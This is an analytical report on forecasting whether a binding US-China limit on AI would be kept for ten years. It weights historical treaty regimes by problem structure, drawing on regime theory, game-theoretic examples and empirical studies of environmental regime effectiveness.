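# Weighting historical regimes by the problem structure they share with AI governance

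## What is being weighted, and what for

States have tried for more than a century to restrain dangerous technologies by agreement. They have signed treaties on poison gas, nuclear weapons and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and some of those treaties held while others failed. As artificial intelligence (AI) has grown more capable, governments and researchers have begun to ask whether states could agree to limit it too, and whether they would keep such an agreement. The leading AI powers have no binding limit on AI between them today, so forecasters have no record for AI itself and turn to the older cases.

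Those cases are few and not much alike. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the ozone treaty, dealt with industrial chemicals for which manufacturers could find substitutes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 deals with weapons on which some governments believe their survival depends. Someone who takes the ozone case as the model for AI will be more hopeful than someone who thinks of the secret weapons laboratories of the Cold War. People tend to pick the analogy that suits them. Weighting is an attempt to make that choice openly. The forecaster writes down how much each precedent counts and why, so anyone who doubts a reason can work out what the forecast would be without it.

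### The terms

In the study of international relations, a *regime* is the set of rules, institutions and shared expectations that governs how states behave on one subject. A regime often centres on a treaty but usually includes more than that. The nuclear non-proliferation regime, for instance, includes the 1968 treaty, the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the informal guidelines by which supplier states control their nuclear exports.

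*Problem structure* means the features of a problem that exist before any agreement, such as who gains and who loses, who can cheat unseen, how many actors matter, and how well anyone understands the problem. A structure is "malign" if the parties' interests conflict and "benign" if they mostly coincide. There are two good reasons to compare regimes only on features that existed before the agreement. First, a forecaster can already observe these features for AI, whereas nobody knows what inspection clauses or penalties a future AI treaty would contain. Second, it keeps the outcome out of the comparison. If a forecaster preferred precedents in which the parties trusted each other, and that trust had grown out of years in which both sides kept their word, the forecaster would be choosing cases partly because they had succeeded and then using them to predict success.

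The *reference class* is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new one, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If a forecaster collects ten regimes and finds that states kept six of them, the base rate is 60%. The choice of class can greatly change this estimate without being noticed. If four of the ten regimes concerned weapons and states kept only one of those, a forecaster who counts only weapons regimes starts from 25%. Narrowing the class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them, and there is no neutral way to decide how narrow it should be.

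Weights let a forecaster treat a regime as somewhat relevant, which is how most people regard most of these precedents, instead of either including it fully or excluding it. A regime's *weight* is its share of the forecast, and the weights add up to 100%. Equal weights give the plain base rate, and a weight of zero leaves a regime out.

### What counts as keeping an agreement

A base rate needs an outcome that means the same thing in every case. This report uses the *ten-year outcome*, which is whether, ten years after an arrangement took effect, its central limit was still in force and the principal states were keeping it. The central limit is the ban or ceiling that the states made the arrangement to establish, so annual meetings and reporting duties do not count. The principal states are those whose cheating would defeat the arrangement's purpose. Ten years is long enough for governments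 and the technology to change, and short enough that most of the regimes worth studying are old enough to assess.

Formal survival alone would be too easy a test, because states seldom abolish a treaty they have stopped obeying. In 1985, ten years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, the Soviet Union, one of its principal parties, was running a large secret germ weapons programme.

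The definition also excludes a limit that expires on schedule after five years, however well the parties behaved while it lasted. This rules out some respectable arms control agreements. The strictness still seems right for this purpose, since a government that gave up an advantage in AI would want to know whether its rivals would still be holding back years later.

The ten-year outcome also excludes the chance that states reach an agreement in the first place, because it covers only what happens after one takes effect. If a forecaster thought that a binding AI limit had a 10% chance of taking effect, and a 60% chance of passing the ten-year test once it had, the chance of both would be 6%. The forecast for the ten-year outcome would be the 60% figure, which assumes that the limit has taken effect.

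### Two invented regimes

Two invented cases illustrate the arithmetic. In regime A, six states agreed to cap the number of large industrial plants of a certain kind, which satellites can photograph and count. Ten years later the cap was in force and all six states were complying. In regime B, a similar group of states banned a compound that a small laboratory can make. By the seventh year, two of the main states were producing it in secret.

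Give a kept regime the value 1 and a broken one the value 0. The forecast is then the sum of each regime's weight multiplied by its value. A forecaster who sees nothing to choose between A and B gives each of them half:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5, or 50%.

Now suppose the forecaster decides that an AI limit would look more like A, on the ground that the most capable models need very large data centres for their training, and that large buildings are hard to hide. The forecaster moves the weights to 80% and 20%:

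(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8, or 80%.

Both sums use the same history of the two regimes, so the extra 30 points come entirely from a judgment about how closely each regime resembles AI governance. A colleague who expects that dangerous models will soon run on a few machines in any office might reverse the weights and get 20%. These two people could agree on every historical fact and still differ by 60 points, so the reasons for a weight deserve at least as much scrutiny as the history.

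Weights affect the forecast only when the regimes' outcomes differ. If the states in regime B had also kept their ban, the sum would be 100% under any weights. (Two cases are far too few to justify that figure, but changing the weights would not correct it.) In a larger set, moving ten points of weight from a broken regime to a kept one raises the forecast by ten points, but moving them between two kept regimes doesn't change it. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it on whether AI is more like a regime that held or one that failed, rather than on which successful treaty it most resembles.

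Uneven weights also have a drawback. With weights of 80% and 20%, the forecast depends mostly on one case, and anything peculiar about that case carries over into the forecast.

### The agreements that exist now

So far governments have mostly agreed to talk to one another about AI and to affirm certain principles. The arrangement with the most at stake is between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments held a dialogue on AI during a round of trade consultations, the first under that mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Days later President Donald Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington, and the White House announced two results, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). One was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next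 meeting due by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The other was a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that both governments confirmed the plan in statements and also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

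It is unclear whether the November round took place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected Trump and Xi's next meeting, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, amid what *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) called fresh friction over American restrictions on AI chips. Five days later, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, still gave November as the date of the coming round. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session since.

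The Shenzhen meeting produced something, though it is hard to tell how much. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no military commitment. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

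Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, gives the September deal its most useful label by classing the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to become more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan notes that the two measures are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development and include no means of enforcement or verification. She also cites a precedent for the language about human control, which is that the two countries affirmed in 2024 the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

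Wider groups have issued declarations. In November 2026, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include the United States and China, reached what the chair of its senior officials called "an important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security dates from the same month.

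Another kind of accord joins some states against the rest, or at least looks that way to those left out. The United States has signed an agreement with nine countries on the supply chains that AI depends on. 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, asked about the agreement in November, objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI.

The forecast instead concerns a binding limit among the principal AI powers, which means at least the United States and China. Lonergan quotes Bessent calling them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". A limit is a rule that forbids or caps something a state or its companies would otherwise do, and it is binding if the governments accept it as an obligation. A cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model would qualify. So would a duty to pass certain tests before release, if both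 governments bound themselves to enforce it. Gilad Abiri comes close to proposing such a duty in his Caixin commentary, where he argues that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system.

Applying the ten-year outcome to the present arrangements shows fairly clearly how they differ from such a limit. The incident channel has no central limit to break. It could go unused for a decade and still exist, and a forecaster who scored that as a success would learn almost nothing about how states behave when an agreement requires them to give something up. The Shenzhen understanding is closer to such a limit because it rules something out, but without a published text, a judge in 2036 would have trouble deciding what counted as a breach.

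The deeper difference is that a binding limit on AI would require states to give up something they want. In an interview carried by AsiaOne, Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. That may well be true, but a cap on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, which a few developers train in large data centres, would inevitably affect competition. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, his Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The good precedents for a binding limit are therefore older regimes under which states gave up something they wanted, even when the subject was as remote from AI as nerve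 gas or refrigerants.

### The order of work

Getting from a pile of such regimes to a forecast takes five steps, and their order matters.

1. Choose the features of problem structure on which to compare AI with the older regimes. They have to be few. With ten regimes and twenty features, a forecaster could find a likeness to almost anything.
2. Check that the features predict outcomes. A resemblance can be vivid and have no bearing on whether states keep their agreements, and it is better to find this out before the scoring, when nobody yet knows which way a feature will push the forecast.
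3. Score AI and each regime on every feature, with reasons. The scores are judgments, and another careful person could reach different ones.
4. Turn the scores into weights, so that a regime counts for more the closer its problem was to AI's, and combine the weights with the ten-year outcomes.
5. Test the result. This means changing the doubtful scores to see how far the forecast moves, and asking whether the same method, applied to the older regimes, would have told the ones that held from the ones that broke.

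## What makes an international problem easy or hard to solve

A forecaster who needs a few features for comparing AI with older regimes can choose from many that political scientists have proposed since the 1970s. The proposals partly overlap, but Mitchell (2006) reviewed the main ones in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* and found no agreement on which features matter most, or even on what to call them.

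Much of this work is about why states create regimes at all. The ten-year outcome applies only once a limit has taken effect, so those theories are only partly relevant to it.

### Benign and malign problems

The simplest scheme ranks problems from benign to malign by how far the parties' interests conflict. Arild Underdal set it out in a chapter of the case-study volume *Environmental regime effectiveness* (Miles et al., 2002). Two ships meeting in a strait face a benign problem, since each captain wants to pass on whichever side the other expects and neither gains by breaking a rule about which side to use.

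Mitchell writes that Underdal and his colleagues traced malignity to the incentives of the underlying game, asymmetries between the parties, and cleavages among them.

Suppose ten states share dirty air. A filter costs the state that installs it 3 units and gives each of the ten states cleaner air worth 1. If all ten install filters, each pays 3 and receives 10, for a net gain of 7. But if one state doesn't install a filter and the other nine do, that state pays nothing and receives 9. A state is always 2 units better off without its own filter, however many others install one, so every state has a reason to break an agreement that benefits all of them.

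Unlike the ten states in that example, the states involved in a problem are often not alike. If a factory town upstream poisons the river of a city downstream, the upstream state bears the cost of any clean-up and the downstream state benefits. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, in *Intergovernmental Institutions*, note that negotiations are easier among states that both cause a problem and suffer from it than between upstream states and their victims.

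Cleavages are the divisions between the parties. If they cross, states that oppose each other on one issue may be allies on another, and a state that loses on one may win on the next. If they reinforce one another, the same states oppose each other on every issue. Two blocs that are rivals in trade, weapons and technology have fewer concessions to exchange, and each is likely to see a loss on one issue as part of a longer defeat.

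Underdal distinguished malignity from two other things. One is uncertainty, meaning how poorly the parties understand the problem. States can have compatible interests and still not know what to do, and research that removes their ignorance does not resolve a conflict of interest. Uncertainty can also make cooperation either harder or easier. Mitchell expects states to be more reluctant to change their behaviour if the science is unclear. But Oran Young, another regime theorist, argued that negotiators who cannot foresee their own future position have a reason to accept terms that would be tolerable in any position. A forecaster who merged uncertainty with malignity would have to assume that it always makes cooperation harder.

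Besides the difficulty of the problem, *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) describes a second factor, problem-solving capacity. This covers the institutional setting, the distribution of power, and the skill and energy of the key players, all of which belong to the parties and their surroundings rather than to the problem. Underdal wanted to explain why states sometimes solve hard problems, so he needed to measure difficulty separately from the capacity to overcome it. The separation proved useful because the project found that malignity did the most harm when combined with uncertainty.

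Capacity is hard to use in forecasting, though, because nobody knows how skilful the people negotiating a limit on AI will be, and an institutional setting may include bodies that the regime itself created.

### Four kinds of game

Other theorists have divided "the underlying game" into more specific types of problem, and *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) reviews their work. Arthur Stein distinguished coordination problems from collaboration problems. Lisa Martin and Michael Zürn identified two more types, assurance and suasion, which are less widely accepted.

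The table below gives invented payoffs for two states, A and B. In each pair A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

| Game, with options 1 and 2 | Both choose 1 | A chooses 1, B chooses 2 | A chooses 2, B chooses 1 | Both choose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination: (1) A's favoured standard, (2) B's favoured standard | 4, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |
| Collaboration: (1) hold back, (2) build | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
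| Assurance: (1) hold back, (2) build | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Suasion: (1) hold back, (2) build | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

In the coordination game, both states want to use the same standard and disagree only about which one. Hasenclever and colleagues cite common weapons standards within NATO and the allocation of radio frequencies. The bargaining can be hard, but once the states settle on a standard, neither gains by switching on its own. If both use A's standard and B switches, B's payoff falls from 3 to 1. Secret cheating would be pointless, so the regime can do without inspectors.

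The collaboration game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by building. A therefore does better by building whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2 when they could have had 3. A promise alone does not help, because each side knows the other still has a reason to break it. Cooperation becomes possible only if the two expect to keep dealing with each other and can see well enough what the other is doing.

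How closely the states need to monitor each other depends on the payoffs. Suppose the payoffs in the table are yearly and that, once A catches B cheating, both states build for the rest of a ten-year period. If both keep the agreement throughout, B gets 10 × 3 = 30. If B cheats from the start and A finds out after two years, B gets (2 × 4) + (8 × 2) = 24, which is less than it would have got by complying. If A takes seven years to find out, B gets (7 × 4) + (3 × 2) = 34. B gains from cheating if detection takes more than five years. The yearly payoffs are the same in every case, so whether the agreement holds depends only on how quickly A detects cheating.

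Assurance problems can be hard to solve even though both states like mutual restraint best, because neither can be sure the other will hold back. A state that holds back gets 1 if the other builds, while a state that builds gets at least 2. When stakes are high and trust is low, building is the cautious choice. Zürn's example is the arrangements by which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent an accidental war. Each needed information about the other more than it needed a means of punishment.

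In a suasion game, one state (A) is better off holding back whatever the other (B) does, and B can take advantage of that. The only stable outcome is that A holds back and B builds, which suits B and leaves A aggrieved. B has no reason of its own to change, so A has to threaten or pay it. Martin's example is the Western embargo on selling high technology to the Soviet bloc. At first the embargo's success depended almost entirely on American export policy, so the smaller allies could keep selling without wrecking it. The United States brought them into line by linking export controls to Marshall Plan aid.

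Zürn ranked the four types of problem by how likely they are to give rise to a regime, with assurance the most likely, followed by coordination, collaboration and suasion. Bernhard Zangl reached a similar order by counting the further problems each type brings. Assurance brings none, and coordination brings only the problem of distribution, meaning who gets the better terms. Collaboration mainly brings problems of monitoring and punishment, and suasion brings all three.

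These rankings concern the creation of regimes, so they need some adjustment for a limit already in force. A coordination problem is hard almost entirely before states reach an agreement, whereas in a collaboration problem they are tempted to cheat for as long as the agreement lasts. Monitoring and punishment therefore deserve more attention than distribution for the ten-year outcome, although a state that comes to resent the agreement's terms may try to reopen them.

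Which game a limit on AI would resemble depends on what the governments believe. If both thought an unrestrained race was more dangerous than losing a lead, they would face an assurance problem, and talking might resolve much of it. If each thought a secret lead was worth having despite the danger, they would face a collaboration problem, and talking would do little to remove the temptation to seek one. The same two countries could move from one game to the other after an election or an accident.

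### What the parties are fighting over

Volker Rittberger and Zürn looked at the object of the conflict instead of the pattern of payoffs. As Hasenclever and colleagues set out, they distinguished four types:

- In a conflict over values, the parties disagree about whether an action is legitimate at all.
- In a conflict over means, they share a goal and disagree about how to reach it.
- In a conflict over an absolutely assessed good, each party wants more of something and does not mind how much the others have. Butter is the standard example.
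- In a conflict over a relatively assessed good, each party judges its share against its rivals' shares, as states do with guns.

They expected regimes to form most readily around absolutely assessed goods, less readily around conflicts over means, and least readily around conflicts over values or relatively assessed goods. Two parties who want the same thing can therefore be either the easiest case or among the hardest, depending on whether either minds the other having it.

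The collaboration game becomes harder to solve as states care more about their payoffs relative to each other's, even if the technology and the treaty stay the same. Suppose each state's satisfaction is its own payoff minus *r* times the other's. If *r* is 0, the state cares only about its own payoff, and if *r* is 1, it cares only about the gap between the two. The gain from mutual restraint over mutual building is then (3 − 3*r*) − (2 − 2*r*), or 1 − *r*. The gain from cheating on a partner who holds back is (4 − *r*) − (3 − 3*r*), or 1 + 2*r*. As *r* rises from 0 to 1, the benefit of an agreement falls from 1 to 0, while the gain from breaking it rises from 1 to 3.

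Scholars disagree about how large *r* usually is. In *Theories of international regimes*, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger trace much of the dispute between schools of regime theory to this point. Realists, who assume that states care about relative gains, tend to give regimes little credit. Neoliberals, who assume that states look to their own gains, expect regimes to be effective and durable. Because *r* can vary with the subject, and a government may well care more about a rival's gains in missiles than in refrigerators, a forecaster doesn't have to pick a school.

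Ernst-Otto Czempiel's older typology sorts subjects into security, economic well-being, and "rule", meaning who gets freedom and political participation. Theorists who used it expected economic subjects to be the easiest to solve, since the parties can divide a gain, and questions of rule to be the hardest. AI does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. The American and Chinese governments have discussed it both during trade consultations and as a military question. A subject's boundaries depend on how governments perceive it, so part of the politics of limiting AI will be an argument over whether to treat the limit as a trade issue or an arms issue.

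### Variables for predicting the treaty

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal wanted to explain why international institutions take such different forms. Mitchell summarises their main variables as distribution problems, enforcement problems, the number of actors and the asymmetries among them, and uncertainty. Their scheme separates who gets the better terms from who will cheat. A single measure of conflict would combine the two, even though a state can be content with its share under a treaty and still be tempted to break it in secret.

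The number of actors whose behavior a treaty must change can be a separate source of difficulty. Mitchell cites a comparison between the Montreal Protocol and the convention that restricts trade in endangered species. Few factories made the chemicals that destroy ozone, but millions of people could smuggle a parrot or a tusk. That difference largely explains why the wildlife convention was much harder to enforce, even though governments signed both.

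In this literature, states can be uncertain about how the world works, what other parties are doing, or what those parties want. With AI, a state can easily face one kind of uncertainty without the others. For example, two governments might agree about how dangerous a model is but have no idea what each other's laboratories are training.

Mitchell sorted the variables into four groups of his own.

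*Incentives* include coordination and collaboration problems, and he adds upstream/downstream problems like the poisoned river. He expects states to be most likely to keep their obligations in coordination problems, less likely in collaboration problems, and least likely in upstream/downstream problems. He also expects them to use sanctions against cheating in collaboration problems and rewards in upstream/downstream ones.

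*Capacities* concern whether a state could comply if it wanted to. Many governments fail to protect a species or a forest because they lack money or trained officials, and threats would not provide either.

*Information* covers both scientific uncertainty and the visibility of behaviour. A state with a motive to cheat is more likely to do so when its behaviour is harder for others to see.

*Norms* are standards of conduct that exist outside the institution. A treaty has an easier start if most governments already consider what it forbids shameful than if it has to establish that norm itself.

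He did not think the four groups covered everything. The other distinctions he mentions include the number of actors, inequalities of power, and the positions that multinational corporations, campaign groups and civil society take on the problem.

### One score or several

Underdal's project measured malignity with a single rating. Breitmeier and colleagues explain that coders judged how the parties themselves saw the problem and rated it from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign). Mitchell reports that Underdal recognised that the distinction was simple and defended it as appropriate on empirical grounds. The small number of regimes gives that defence some support, since the project had fewer than forty usable cases and replacing the rating with six yes-or-no variables would create 64 possible combinations.

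Mitchell accepts that an aggregate score helps to identify how difficult a problem is and what success would require, but he objects that it discards the information needed to predict what kind of agreement states will design. In 1911, for example, Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop their seal hunts altogether, and Mitchell and colleagues attribute the fur seal treaty's success to the use of payments instead of mutual restraint. This problem could score 3 out of 4, and so could one in which every party hunted and hid its catch. Inspectors would be the obvious remedy for hidden catches, but they would not have persuaded Canada and Japan to give up a profitable trade.

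A single difficulty score causes trouble for weighting too, even though a forecaster does not know how an AI treaty would be designed. Suppose each feature is scored from 0 to 1, with 1 for the value that makes agreement hardest. A new problem in which cheating is invisible and the gains are even scores 1 on verifiability and 0 on distributional stakes. Regime C has the same two scores. In regime D, cheating is easy to see and the gains are lopsided, so its scores are 0 and 1. All three total 1, so someone who compared totals would treat C and D as equally good precedents. Compared feature by feature, C differs from the new problem by 0 and D differs by a total of 2.

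Separate features are therefore better for choosing precedents, provided there are few of them, but they do not fully solve Underdal's problem. A forecaster who adds up the differences between two regimes still reduces those differences to one number, and assumes that a one-point difference matters equally on every feature.

### The five features

The comparison with AI uses five features: dual use, verifiability, the dominance of private firms, the pace of change, and distributional stakes. Some of these have more support in regime theory than others.

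| Feature | Nearest variables in regime theory | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Monitoring in collaboration games; visibility of behaviour | Strong |
| Distributional stakes | Asymmetry; distribution problems; relatively assessed goods | Strong |
| Dominance of private firms | Number of actors; positions of corporations | Partial |
| Pace of change | Uncertainty; change in problem structure over time | Partial |
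| Dual use | No direct equivalent | Later addition |

Of these features, verifiability has the strongest case for inclusion. The ten-year calculation above shows why theorists of collaboration care about it, and Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about pollution, where regulators can trace a discharge from a single pipe more easily than run-off from a thousand fields. The feature also extends the older idea by taking into account what an inspection would reveal. Counting a fishing fleet exposes few national secrets, but inspecting a data centre might expose many, and a state could refuse inspection for that reason without intending to cheat.

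Distributional stakes combine how unequal the gains would be with how much the parties mind, which the theorists treated separately. This report combines them because they cause trouble only when both are present. An uneven bargain over butter, for example, need not trouble anyone. The theory links distributional stakes more firmly to whether agreements are made than to whether they survive. They still matter for survival, because a concern with relative position also raises the reward for cheating.

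Theorists have given firms a smaller role. The players in the games above are states, and companies appear, if at all, as additional actors to monitor or as lobbyists. Mitchell and colleagues ask whether economic interests align with an agreement's aim or oppose it, which leaves open whether dominance by firms makes a problem easier or harder to solve. A few large producers are easier to supervise than millions of traders, as the ozone case shows, but they may also have the money and expertise to resist. The idea that private dominance is an obstacle to governing AI is therefore a hypothesis that goes beyond the general theory.

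The theory also gives more reason to watch the pace of change than to be confident about its effect. Mitchell notes that problem structure varies over time even if it is the same across agreements, and that uncertainty tends to fall as science advances. With a fast-moving technology, uncertainty might rise instead, because existing knowledge goes out of date. Mitchell and colleagues observe that states which expect rapid change often make their treaties easier to amend. They also note that new technology sometimes shrinks a problem, and they consider research on how institutions develop over time underdeveloped.

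None of the typologies has a variable for dual use. This is less surprising given that twelve of the fourteen regimes in Underdal's project dealt with the environment, and the other two with satellite communication and nuclear non-proliferation. The case for including dual use has to rest on its effects. A state that gives up a technology with both civilian and military uses loses prosperity as well as relative power, and the civilian use can hide the military one. But distributional stakes and verifiability already cover part of these effects. If a forecaster scores all three features high for the same reason, that reason counts more than once, and regimes that share it with AI will look more similar to AI than they should.

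The five variables leave out several that the theorists thought important. The most serious omissions are probably the number of actors and how well the parties understand the danger, since both are ordinarily considered part of problem structure. The private-firms feature captures a little about the number of actors, but it cannot distinguish a treaty between two governments from one among a hundred and fifty. The pace of change is only a weak indicator of how well the parties understand the danger, because a slow-moving problem can be just as poorly understood as a fast one.

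Omitting capacity matters less for a limit whose main parties are the United States and China, since both could police their own large data centres if they chose to. It would matter more if dangerous models came to run on ordinary machines in countries with weak regulators. Omitting norms is harder to justify, because existing revulsion against a weapon may provide some of the restraint that a treaty is meant to provide. Norms are also hard to score fairly, since a treaty may have helped create the taboo that now supports it. The five features also leave out reinforcing cleavages and the state of the wider relationship between the parties, which Zürn listed among his secondary influences. Two regimes could match on all five features even though one was between friendly neighbours and the other between enemies.

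## How well the structure of a problem predicts the outcome

Giving some regimes more weight than others makes sense only if regimes that faced similar problems tended to have similar outcomes. Otherwise, a forecaster would do best to count every regime equally, since unequal weights would discard part of the record for no benefit. Two research projects have measured the link between problem structure and outcome across many regimes. Most of their cases are environmental treaties, and neither project was designed to measure whether agreements last.

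### The two databases

The Oslo-Seattle project, which Underdal, Edward Miles and others published in 2002, rated malignity from 1 to 4. Its team wrote case studies of fourteen regimes and turned them into scores. Miles wrote the two chapters on non-environmental subjects, one of which covers nuclear non-proliferation from 1945 to 1995. Fourteen cases are too few for most statistical methods, so the team split the regimes into components, and into phases before and after major changes. This produced 44 cases, of which 37 were usable in a study of effectiveness.

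The project scored success in two ways. *Behavioural change* compares what the parties did with what they would probably have done without the regime. *Problem-solving*, the more demanding measure, is how far the regime moved the outcome from that baseline towards the "collective optimum", the point beyond which no party could gain without another losing. Young (2011) reports in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* that regimes changed behaviour in half of the project's cases and played a significant role in solving the problem in 35%.

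The International Regimes Database divides 23 regimes into 92 elements. Experts coded each element on more than 200 variables. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, separately coded each of 80 elements, and one expert coded each of the other 12. The analysis counts each coding as an observation, for a total of 172. The malignity score combines the strength of the parties' incentives to disobey with the incompatibility of their interests.

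Both datasets hold less information than these totals suggest. Two phases of the whaling regime share much of their history, and two experts' ratings of the same element describe a single case. The projects also overlap, since both include whaling, the ozone layer, trade in endangered species and European air pollution. The experts knew how each regime had turned out when they rated its problem, so they may have rated problems as more malign where the regime failed. That would exaggerate the link between structure and outcome.

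### Malignity and uncertainty

Breitmeier and colleagues ran similar tests on both datasets, beginning with partial correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, and a partial correlation removes the influence of another variable. They controlled for one other variable at a time and averaged the results.

| Dataset | Outcome | Malignity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
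| Oslo-Seattle | Behavioural change | −0.11 | −0.36 |
| Oslo-Seattle | Problem-solving | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| International Regimes Database | Compliance | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| International Regimes Database | Problem change | −0.31 | −0.20 |

All eight figures are negative, so regimes did worse on malign problems and on poorly understood ones. In the Oslo-Seattle data, though, the figures for malignity are close to zero. To see how small they are, suppose that half of all regimes succeed and that a researcher divides them evenly into a more malign and a less malign half. A correlation of −0.11 would mean that 44.5% of the more malign half succeeded, against 55.5% of the rest. At −0.27 the shares would be 36.5% and 63.5%. (The real scales have more than two values, so this is a rough translation.)

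The mix of cases may explain part of the difference between the datasets. On a common scale from 0 to 1, malignity averages 0.72 in the Oslo-Seattle cases and 0.55 in the database. A set of mostly hard problems has fewer easy ones for comparison.

Compliance is the measure closest to whether states keep a limit. The evidence that malignity affects compliance weakened when Breitmeier and colleagues estimated the effects of several variables at once. Malignity then had almost no effect in the database. Its coefficient was slightly negative in two models, slightly positive in a third, and always smaller than its standard error. Uncertainty had a large effect. In the simplest model, each step up the uncertainty scale cut the odds of high compliance to about a seventh of what they had been.

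However, this test may understate how well malignity predicts the ten-year outcome. The database's measure multiplies how well states complied by how much the regime caused them to comply. If states kept an agreement because it suited them anyway, as they often do with benign problems, the regime gets a low score. The same agreement would count as kept under the ten-year outcome, so benign problems could have a larger advantage there than the database shows.

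In the Oslo-Seattle data, malignity did the most harm when combined with uncertainty, and it had less effect when the problem was well understood. Breitmeier and colleagues found a weaker version of this interaction in the database for problem change, and none for compliance.

They also used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome. A solid understanding of the problem appeared in all but one of the Oslo-Seattle combinations that led to high effectiveness. One of these combinations applied to malign problems and consisted of good knowledge, majority voting and a balance of power that favoured the states pushing for action. A regime can therefore be highly effective even when its problem is malign.

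In the database, the power of the states pushing for action was also related to compliance, but not consistently. The correlation between a power advantage for these states and compliance was 0.53 where interests were most incompatible and −0.14 where they largely converged. The pattern reversed when Breitmeier and colleagues measured malignity by the incentive to defect instead, so these results are a poor basis for fine distinctions between regimes.

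The five features chosen for comparing regimes with AI leave out several variables, including uncertainty, which is the best-supported predictor in both datasets. A forecaster should therefore assess separately how well the parties to each older regime understood their problem, and be wary if the most heavily weighted regimes all differ from AI in that respect.

### Nineteen to one

Underdal also expressed the Oslo-Seattle results as odds, which make structure look like a far stronger predictor. In the figures Breitmeier and colleagues quote from him, the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one (a probability of 95%) when a high-capacity system dealt with a fairly well understood problem that was not malign. They were one to eight (about 11%) when a low-capacity system faced a malign and highly uncertain problem.

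The difference of 84 points can't all be attributed to problem structure, because the two situations differ in malignity, uncertainty and capacity, and capacity is not part of problem structure. The odds of success in the first situation are 152 times those in the second. If the three factors contributed equally and independently, each would change the odds by a factor of about 5.3. Making the problem malign and leaving the other two factors favourable would then lower the chance of success from 95% to 78%. Even that drop is probably too large, because Underdal found that good knowledge weakens the effect of malignity.

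The odds also compare extremes, and most regimes fall between them. The outcome is an improvement in behaviour, which could be large and still last less than ten years.

### The declines that nobody predicted

Breitmeier and colleagues came closest to testing durability when they examined whether a regime's effectiveness rose or fell from one phase to the next as their model predicted. The model included problem structure, power, decision rules and whichever feature of the regime itself had predicted best, which was the level of collaboration in one dataset and the depth and density of the rules in the other. The model therefore used more information than anyone has about a future AI treaty.

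It did fairly well at identifying improvements. In the Oslo-Seattle data it identified 72% of the increases in behavioural change and 55% of those in problem-solving. In the database it identified 80% of the increases in compliance and 82% of those in problem change. It also predicted many improvements that never came, and only 41% of the predicted increases in compliance occurred.

On declines it failed completely. None of the declines it predicted happened, and it missed every decline that did.

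Their tabulation also records very few declines between phases, all of them in problem change. It records none in the other three outcomes, including compliance, so the data can hardly show what precedes a breakdown in compliance. A better statistical method would not remove this difficulty.

The model's mistakes also have no simple correction. About two-thirds of its wrong predictions in the database were too optimistic, while 75–80% of those in the Oslo-Seattle data were too pessimistic.

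Young cites the North Pacific fur seal regime, which neither dataset includes, as one that succeeded for a time and then declined or collapsed. He notes that Europe's air pollution regime was slow to gain traction and became more effective later. A forecaster who scored these two problems at the outset could have predicted the early years correctly but missed the later change.

There is some evidence that a regime with a favourable structure works better, but almost none that it would survive a change of government or a new technology in its eighth year. This should lower confidence in any ten-year forecast that relies on structure.

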